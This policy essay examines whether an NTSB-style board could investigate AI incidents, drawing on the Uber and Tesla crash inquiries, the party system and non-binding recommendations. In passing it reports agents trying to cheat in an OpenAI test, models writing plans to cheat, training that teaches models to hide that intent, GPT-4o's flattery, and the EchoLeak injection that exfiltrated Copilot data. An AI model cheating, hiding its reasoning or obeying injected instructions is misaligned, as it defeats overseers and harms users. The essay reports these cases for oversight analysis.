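The NTSB has already investigated failures of machine-learning systems in cars. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Uber was a party to the investigation, and its data let the NTSB reconstruct what the software had done. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier path each time the label changed, so it failed to predict that she would enter the car's lane. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving.

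In November 2019, the board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". The contributing factors included Uber's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures", its "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" and its lack of adequate mechanisms to address operators' "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The board attributed all three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". It also listed the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing" as contributing factors.

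Only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges. A county attorney announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash.

The decision not to charge Uber came eight months before the report, so the board's wording could not have influenced it. Still, a report that assigns no legal fault can affect how the public sees an accident, and this one listed a distracted woman before the company that had trained and supervised her. But because Uber never stood trial, the NTSB's investigation also produced the fullest public account of what the company had done wrong.

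### Tesla's removal from an investigation

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver, Walter Huang. Tesla joined the investigation as a party and soon published details from the car's logs. It wrote that the car had detected no hands on the wheel for six seconds before the crash, and that Huang had a clear view of the barrier for about five seconds. The NTSB objected. After Tesla blamed Huang in another statement in April, the agency announced that it had revoked the company's party status.

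Tesla maintained that it had chosen to withdraw so that it could correct misleading claims about Autopilot. It said the NTSB had threatened to remove it if it made further statements during an inquiry that could last one to two years, and accused the agency of caring more about headlines than about safety. The NTSB replied that Tesla had broken the agreement it had signed, and that releasing incomplete information encourages speculation and wrong assumptions about the cause.

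Tesla had a reasonable complaint, because a party must keep quiet for a year or more while its critics may say what they like. But Tesla's statements described what Huang had failed to do and left out what the car had done, which shows why the rule exists. The board found in February 2020 that Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier because of the system's limitations. It also found that Huang had not reacted, probably because a game on his phone distracted him and he relied too heavily on Autopilot. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement contributed to the crash.

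The investigation continued because Tesla promised to keep providing technical help and the NTSB could compel evidence anyway. Losing party status is therefore a mild penalty for a company that doesn't mind a public dispute. AI developers are used to publishing their own accounts quickly, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, and silence could be dangerous if other companies need to fix the same weakness. An AI board could keep the NTSB's rule that parties get its approval before issuing safety warnings, but the board would have to respond within hours.

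### Conflicts of interest

The party system has troubled people at the NTSB too. Jim Hall, its chairman in the late 1990s, commissioned a study from the research organisation RAND. Salon (1999) reported that many saw the agency's use of "potential defendants as key information suppliers" as its glaring weakness. RAND's study, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), concluded that the arrangement works well in most circumstances, but that its conflicts of interest may damage an investigation's integrity or appear to. Its recommendations included ways to strengthen the party process. The issue persisted, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2007) reported that some experts thought the agency should turn more to government laboratories and universities.

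According to Salon, defenders of the system argue that it produces balanced findings because every party has a conflict of interest. An airline, for example, will challenge an engine maker that blames the airline's maintenance. This works when several parties understand the machine, which is often not the case with AI. A hospital or bank that uses a closed model seldom knows how the developer trained it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had built the models and designed and run the test, while Hugging Face could check little beyond what had happened on its own systems.

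Few outsiders are well placed to investigate an AI failure. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, warn that regulators with access to confidential data may lack the expertise to analyse it. They suggest that developers set up secure access for investigators, on site or through special interfaces, and cite the joint tests that the British and American AI safety institutes ran on OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Competitors have the right skills, but they have their own conflicts of interest, and a developer would resist showing them its training methods. The most realistic arrangement is probably a small permanent staff with industry experience and a legal right to run the model themselves, so that they don't have to rely on the developer's description of it.

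### What the victims get

People harmed by an AI system may feel that an inquiry without blame lets the company off. The usual answer in transport is that courts and prosecutors deal with blame, but this assumes that someone does hold the company to account. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. Since the database's editors began tagging official responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and operated the system drew few or no formal responses. Organisations tended to get more substantial responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post, though the evidence for this difference is tentative. Press coverage also skews the sample as a whole.

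A no-blame board might help victims more than it hurt them. Few individuals can afford to find out why a model failed, and if the board followed the NTSB's rules, they could use its investigators' factual reports in court. Under those rules, however, the company's engineers take part in the inquiry, while the victims' representatives do not. According to the air safety site PlaneSafe, RAND suggested letting claimants and their lawyers ask the NTSB to reconsider when a lawsuit turns up new evidence. An AI board could easily do the same. The board could not replace liability law, though, and victims with no legal claim might receive only an explanation.

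### Whether an AI failure has a cause that anyone can state

A large AI model acquires its behaviour in training, and even its developer may be unable to say which part of the training caused a failure. This can make the cause harder to trace than that of a broken turbine blade, where a metallurgist can examine the fracture.

Two incidents from spring 2025 that Ezell and colleagues discuss show that some causes are much easier to establish than others. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok began to mention an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Investigators can identify a cause of this kind from a record of changes and test it by reversing the change. In April, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had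 all its own records but could not name a definite cause. It suggested only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of AI agent failures into three groups. System factors include the training, the system prompt and the software around the model. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent came across. The last group, "cognitive errors", covers visible mistakes such as overlooking or misunderstanding an input. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

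Logs are best at establishing context. A complete log records what the user asked, what the agent read and which tools it used, so it can show that a malicious instruction arrived in an email and that a filter failed to stop it. With a record of changes, it can show that a failure began with a particular update. But the log cannot show why training left the model inclined to obey the instruction.

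Mistakes of understanding fall in between. In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether the assistant had mistaken the hidden commands for a trusted request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Investigators might be able to tell from the written reasoning that many models produce, and OpenAI's models have written out plans to cheat before carrying them out. But a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that led to its action, and Ansari considers it an open question whether anyone can trust it as evidence. Training can make the reasoning less reliable, because a model penalised for writing about cheating may learn to hide the intention and cheat anyway.

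AI investigators have one advantage over crash investigators because they can run the same model again, remove a suspicious email or change one instruction, and count how often the failure recurs. To do this, they need the exact model version, its settings, the surrounding software and the original inputs. Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing, so an investigator who arrived late might not be able to get the original inputs. Rerunning is much less practical for finding causes in training, since testing whether certain data were responsible may mean training a model again.

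A probable cause can be useful even if it doesn't explain a model's inner workings. In Tempe, the board identified decisions about risk assessment and supervision that Uber could change, without needing to work out why the software took a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators need technical logs as well as records of design changes after release, the safeguards in place, who approved decisions, and how staff could raise concerns. In the OpenAI case, such records could show why staff let the test continue after the first alert, even if nobody ever established why the agents had tried to cheat.

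A board that can't explain a model's behavior may blame the nearest human, whose mistake is easier to describe. RAND recommended that the NTSB adopt a broader statement of causation, and an AI board would need one even more. The board should also be free to call a cause undetermined, as the NTSB sometimes does, and to publish the explanations it tested and the evidence it lacked.

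## Recommendations without the power to enforce them

Once the NTSB has worked out why an accident happened, it has to persuade someone else to fix the problem. In aviation, this is often the FAA, which can turn a recommendation into a rule. AI has no regulator with equally broad powers, so a board modelled on the NTSB might publish sound recommendations that nobody is required to follow.

### How a recommendation works

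The NTSB addresses each recommendation to whoever is best placed to act on it. Of the 138 it issued in fiscal year 2025, 56 went to federal agencies, 39 to private companies, and the rest to trade associations, states, cities, unions and foreign governments. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* explains that the agency can issue a recommendation at any point in an investigation and then follows it up until closing the file, usually several years later.

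The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the secretary of transportation, but not manufacturers, to reply to NTSB recommendations. The reply must come in writing within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all. It must also include a timetable for anything the department will adopt and reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the reply in a free public database. In July, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) adopted procedures that allow 30 days for urgent recommendations. They also require its agencies to meet the NTSB at least quarterly and to report deadlocks over regulatory cost to the department's leadership.

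The NTSB grades recipients' responses to its recommendations. According to its *Status Explanation*, the response to an open recommendation is "acceptable" if the recipient plans to do what the board asked, or something that would work as well. It is "unacceptable" if the recipient disagrees, offers a poor substitute or takes too long. The board closes a recommendation when the recipient has finished the work, or when further argument seems pointless. It has separate grades for recipients who never replied and for those who convince it that the recommendation would not work.

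The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists an acceptance rate for the agency's recommendations of 80.5% in 1988 and 82.2% in 2008, with little change in between. FleetOwner's *NTSB celebrates 50 years of saving lives* reported that the rate was still above 80% in 2017, the agency's fiftieth anniversary.

That is a high rate for a body that cannot order anything, but it includes easy and hard requests alike. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in Washington state in 2022, the manufacturer revised its maintenance manual as the board had asked. Expensive requests to regulators do worse. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, analysed the board's recommendations to the FAA since 2000. In nearly a quarter of cases, the FAA had refused or acted inadequately, or the board had replaced the recommendation after another crash. In one from 2016, the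 board asked for flight data recorders on charter and commuter aircraft. It had repeated the request five times, after accidents that killed at least 19 people in total.

### Why the board has no power to enforce

Because the NTSB writes no rules, it never has to investigate its own rules or weigh safety against cost. Randy Babbitt, who ran the FAA from 2009 to 2011, told Featherston and colleagues that the agency must send proposed rules to the White House budget office with a cost-benefit analysis, while the NTSB is "not under those restraints". The board can therefore state what would have prevented an accident and leave others to consider the cost. The drawback is that some recommendations may cost more than they are worth, and the recipient will often argue that they do. The word "cost" appears in the correspondence on 90 of the recommendations for which the board called the FAA's response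 unacceptable.

With enforcement powers, the board would have to do this analysis itself and defend its orders in court. It would then have much the same constraints as the FAA.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Six weeks later, the NTSB (2025) urgently recommended banning helicopters from the area when certain runways were in use and finding them another route. Within three days, the FAA (2025) announced that it was permanently closing the stretch of helicopter route in that area.

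The final report, a year after the crash, led to a much longer dispute. The board made 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026). It found that the FAA had let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from aeroplanes, and had failed to act on earlier warnings. Thirty-three of the recommendations went to the FAA.

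The FAA's answers appeared on 18 May 2026, the last day of the 90-day period. The FAA told The Air Current that it had already dealt with seven recommendations and would deal with more than half by the end of 2027. On many others it wrote only that it was "reviewing" or "evaluating" them. In September the board graded 11 of the 33 answers unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*).

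The main disagreement is over a system called ADS-B. Most aircraft in busy airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. The board wants them to carry ADS-B In as well, which receives those broadcasts and warns the crew of nearby traffic. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told senators that ADS-B In would have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before. The jet's pilots actually had 19.5 seconds, and the helicopter crew got no alert. The FAA promised to start writing rules on equipment, but the board complained that the FAA had not committed to requiring ADS-B In.

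The board has asked for this equipment since 2008. It first called for a collision-avoidance system in 1969, and getting one took two decades and an act of Congress (Homendy, 2026, *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*).

Congress is again the board's best hope. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which contains an ADS-B In mandate, but the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed under the House's fast-track procedure. The NTSB (2026) objected in February that the House's own bill, the ALERT Act, left out the mandate. By late March lawmakers had revised the bill enough to satisfy the board, and the House passed it in April by 396 votes to 10. The two chambers then failed to agree on a common text before their August recess, according to *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026), and Homendy was still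 pressing them in mid-September.

A recommendation to close one route took effect within days, while one to fit new equipment across an industry had still not taken effect almost twenty months after the crash. An AI board could expect similarly mixed results. A developer might readily cut a test environment off from the internet but resist delaying a profitable model.

### Tesla and the 2017 recommendations

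Tesla's case is a closer parallel because the recommendation went to the company itself. In May 2016, a Model S with Autopilot switched on drove into the side of a lorry in Florida, killing the car's driver. In September 2017, the board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find better ways to check that drivers were paying attention. The other five replied, but in February 2020, at the meeting on Walter Huang's death, the board's chairman said 881 days had passed without an answer from Tesla.

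In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. The recall followed an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can order recalls. The NTSB had identified the problem six years earlier and published findings that the regulator could use, but the board could not require Tesla to act on them.

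### Who would receive an AI board's recommendations?

After a case like the Hugging Face breach, an AI board would probably send recommendations to OpenAI on how it isolates its tests and responds to alerts, to other developers that run similar tests, and to Hugging Face on its security. None of these companies would have to reply. The board could also write to the FDA about a medical algorithm, or to a banking regulator about a lending model, but no federal agency writes general safety rules for the most advanced models. The European Commission's AI Office comes closer to that role, and the NTSB does send recommendations abroad, but an American board would be in a weak position if the most useful recipient of its recommendations were a European regulator.

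Unlike separate promises, a rule also binds competitors. Without one, a developer that spends two months on extra tests loses ground to one that skips them, so even a company that agrees with the board has a reason to wait for the others. Airlines don't lose ground this way when the FAA requires new equipment, because their rivals must install it too.

### Proposals with more force

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes compulsory recommendations in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Each developer of advanced models would write a "national security case" before release, a structured argument that the model does not pose, for example, an unacceptable cyber threat. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. A government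 agency would then help contain the danger, investigate the cause and recommend changes. All relevant developers would have to make those changes, including developers that had no part in the incident.

In the paper's hypothetical case, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to electricity grid staff. The agency gets the logs and access to the model, and finds that a new trick got past the filter meant to block such requests. The agency then collects more inputs that beat the filter and orders every developer to test against them before releasing a model. Any developer that had not considered this kind of attack must add it to its security case.

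The proposal would solve the problem of competitors who hold back, but it would also give one agency two jobs that aviation divides between the NTSB and the FAA. This is closer to how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission works, which investigates reactor accidents and then changes its own rules. The agency might have to investigate its own orders, and engineers might speak less freely to it. Because the proposal covers only models that are already public, it would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing.

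By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow a model down, restrict access to it, suspend it or shut it off, depending on the threat, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost $20 million a day, about fifteen times what a company at that threshold earns daily from those systems.

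Shutting down a model stops the immediate harm, whereas Ortega's agency would find the cause and then change how the whole industry works. A department that could only shut down models could act on an urgent warning from an investigative board, but it would otherwise be of limited use to the board, since most recommendations concern lasting changes to testing, monitoring or design. The bill would also help investigators directly by requiring companies to report certain incidents and preserve evidence, including the model itself.

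Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have introduced a milder bill. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would require large developers of advanced models to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. It is based on one part of a broader draft that drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. If the law required it, auditors could check whether a developer had followed an investigative board's recommendations. Both bills, like the proposal for a cyber and AI review board, will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

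### Pressure without compulsion

Defenders of the NTSB model can reply that publicity largely makes up for the lack of enforcement power. But publicity had little effect on Tesla, whose customers kept buying its cars. Pressure from Congress can be stronger, but the dispute over ADS-B In shows how slowly Congress acts even when the two chambers want roughly the same thing.

Insurers and large customers could act sooner. An insurer can ask whether a hospital that uses AI follows a recommendation before covering it, and a bank can write the recommendation into its contract with a developer. As a buyer, the federal government could do the same. This works best on companies that need the contract or the insurance. A developer with plenty of other customers might refuse, and one that gives its model away has no contract to lose.

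The easiest improvement would be to put AI developers under the same duty as the transportation secretary. Each would have to state publicly, by a deadline, whether it accepts a recommendation, and give its timetable or its reasons for refusing. Tesla, which stayed silent for 881 days, would have had to answer by the deadline. Insurers and Congress would learn which companies had refused, and the board could later check whether the others had kept their promises, as Shneiderman wanted and GovAI proposes for repairs. Some answers would have to stay confidential for a while, since a letter describing an unrepaired security flaw could help attackers.

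A developer with a duty to respond to recommendations could still reply and do nothing, as the FAA's vaguer letters to the NTSB suggest, so the duty works better when a regulator can require action.

### Would the findings arrive in time?

The board's report on the Washington collision took a year, which is quick by its standards. Airliners fly for decades, so a lesson learned after a year still protects many passengers. But a developer may have replaced an AI model several times in that period, so a recommendation about weaknesses specific to that model would be worth little.

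Many causes of a failure remain after the model is retired. If staff let a test continue after an alert because nobody had clear authority to stop it, the same staff will test the next model under the same procedure. Successive models may also share training methods and data. A late report could still be useful on these matters if it was not mostly about the retired model's defects.

For more urgent problems, the board would need interim recommendations. The NTSB issued 14 urgent recommendations in 2025, but they do not always come quickly. After a commuter train caught fire near Philadelphia that February, the agency did not send urgent recommendations to the operator until the end of September, after several more fires in the same type of railcar. Companies can also act before they receive a formal recommendation. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* reports 356 "safety actions"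 that year, and the Philadelphia operator issued a new emergency procedure after talking to investigators.

An AI board would have to act within days or weeks, often before it knew the full cause, which is possible when the danger is clear. The NTSB could see that the route was unsafe without knowing why the helicopter crew had failed to avoid the jet. After a breach like OpenAI's, a board could quickly ask every developer to cut outside connections from its most dangerous tests, preserve its logs and look for the same weakness. A request to keep a network connection closed is easy to withdraw if it proves mistaken. The board should be slower to recommend changes in training, because the evidence takes longer to gather and a developer that retrains a model on bad advice cannot easily recover the time and money.
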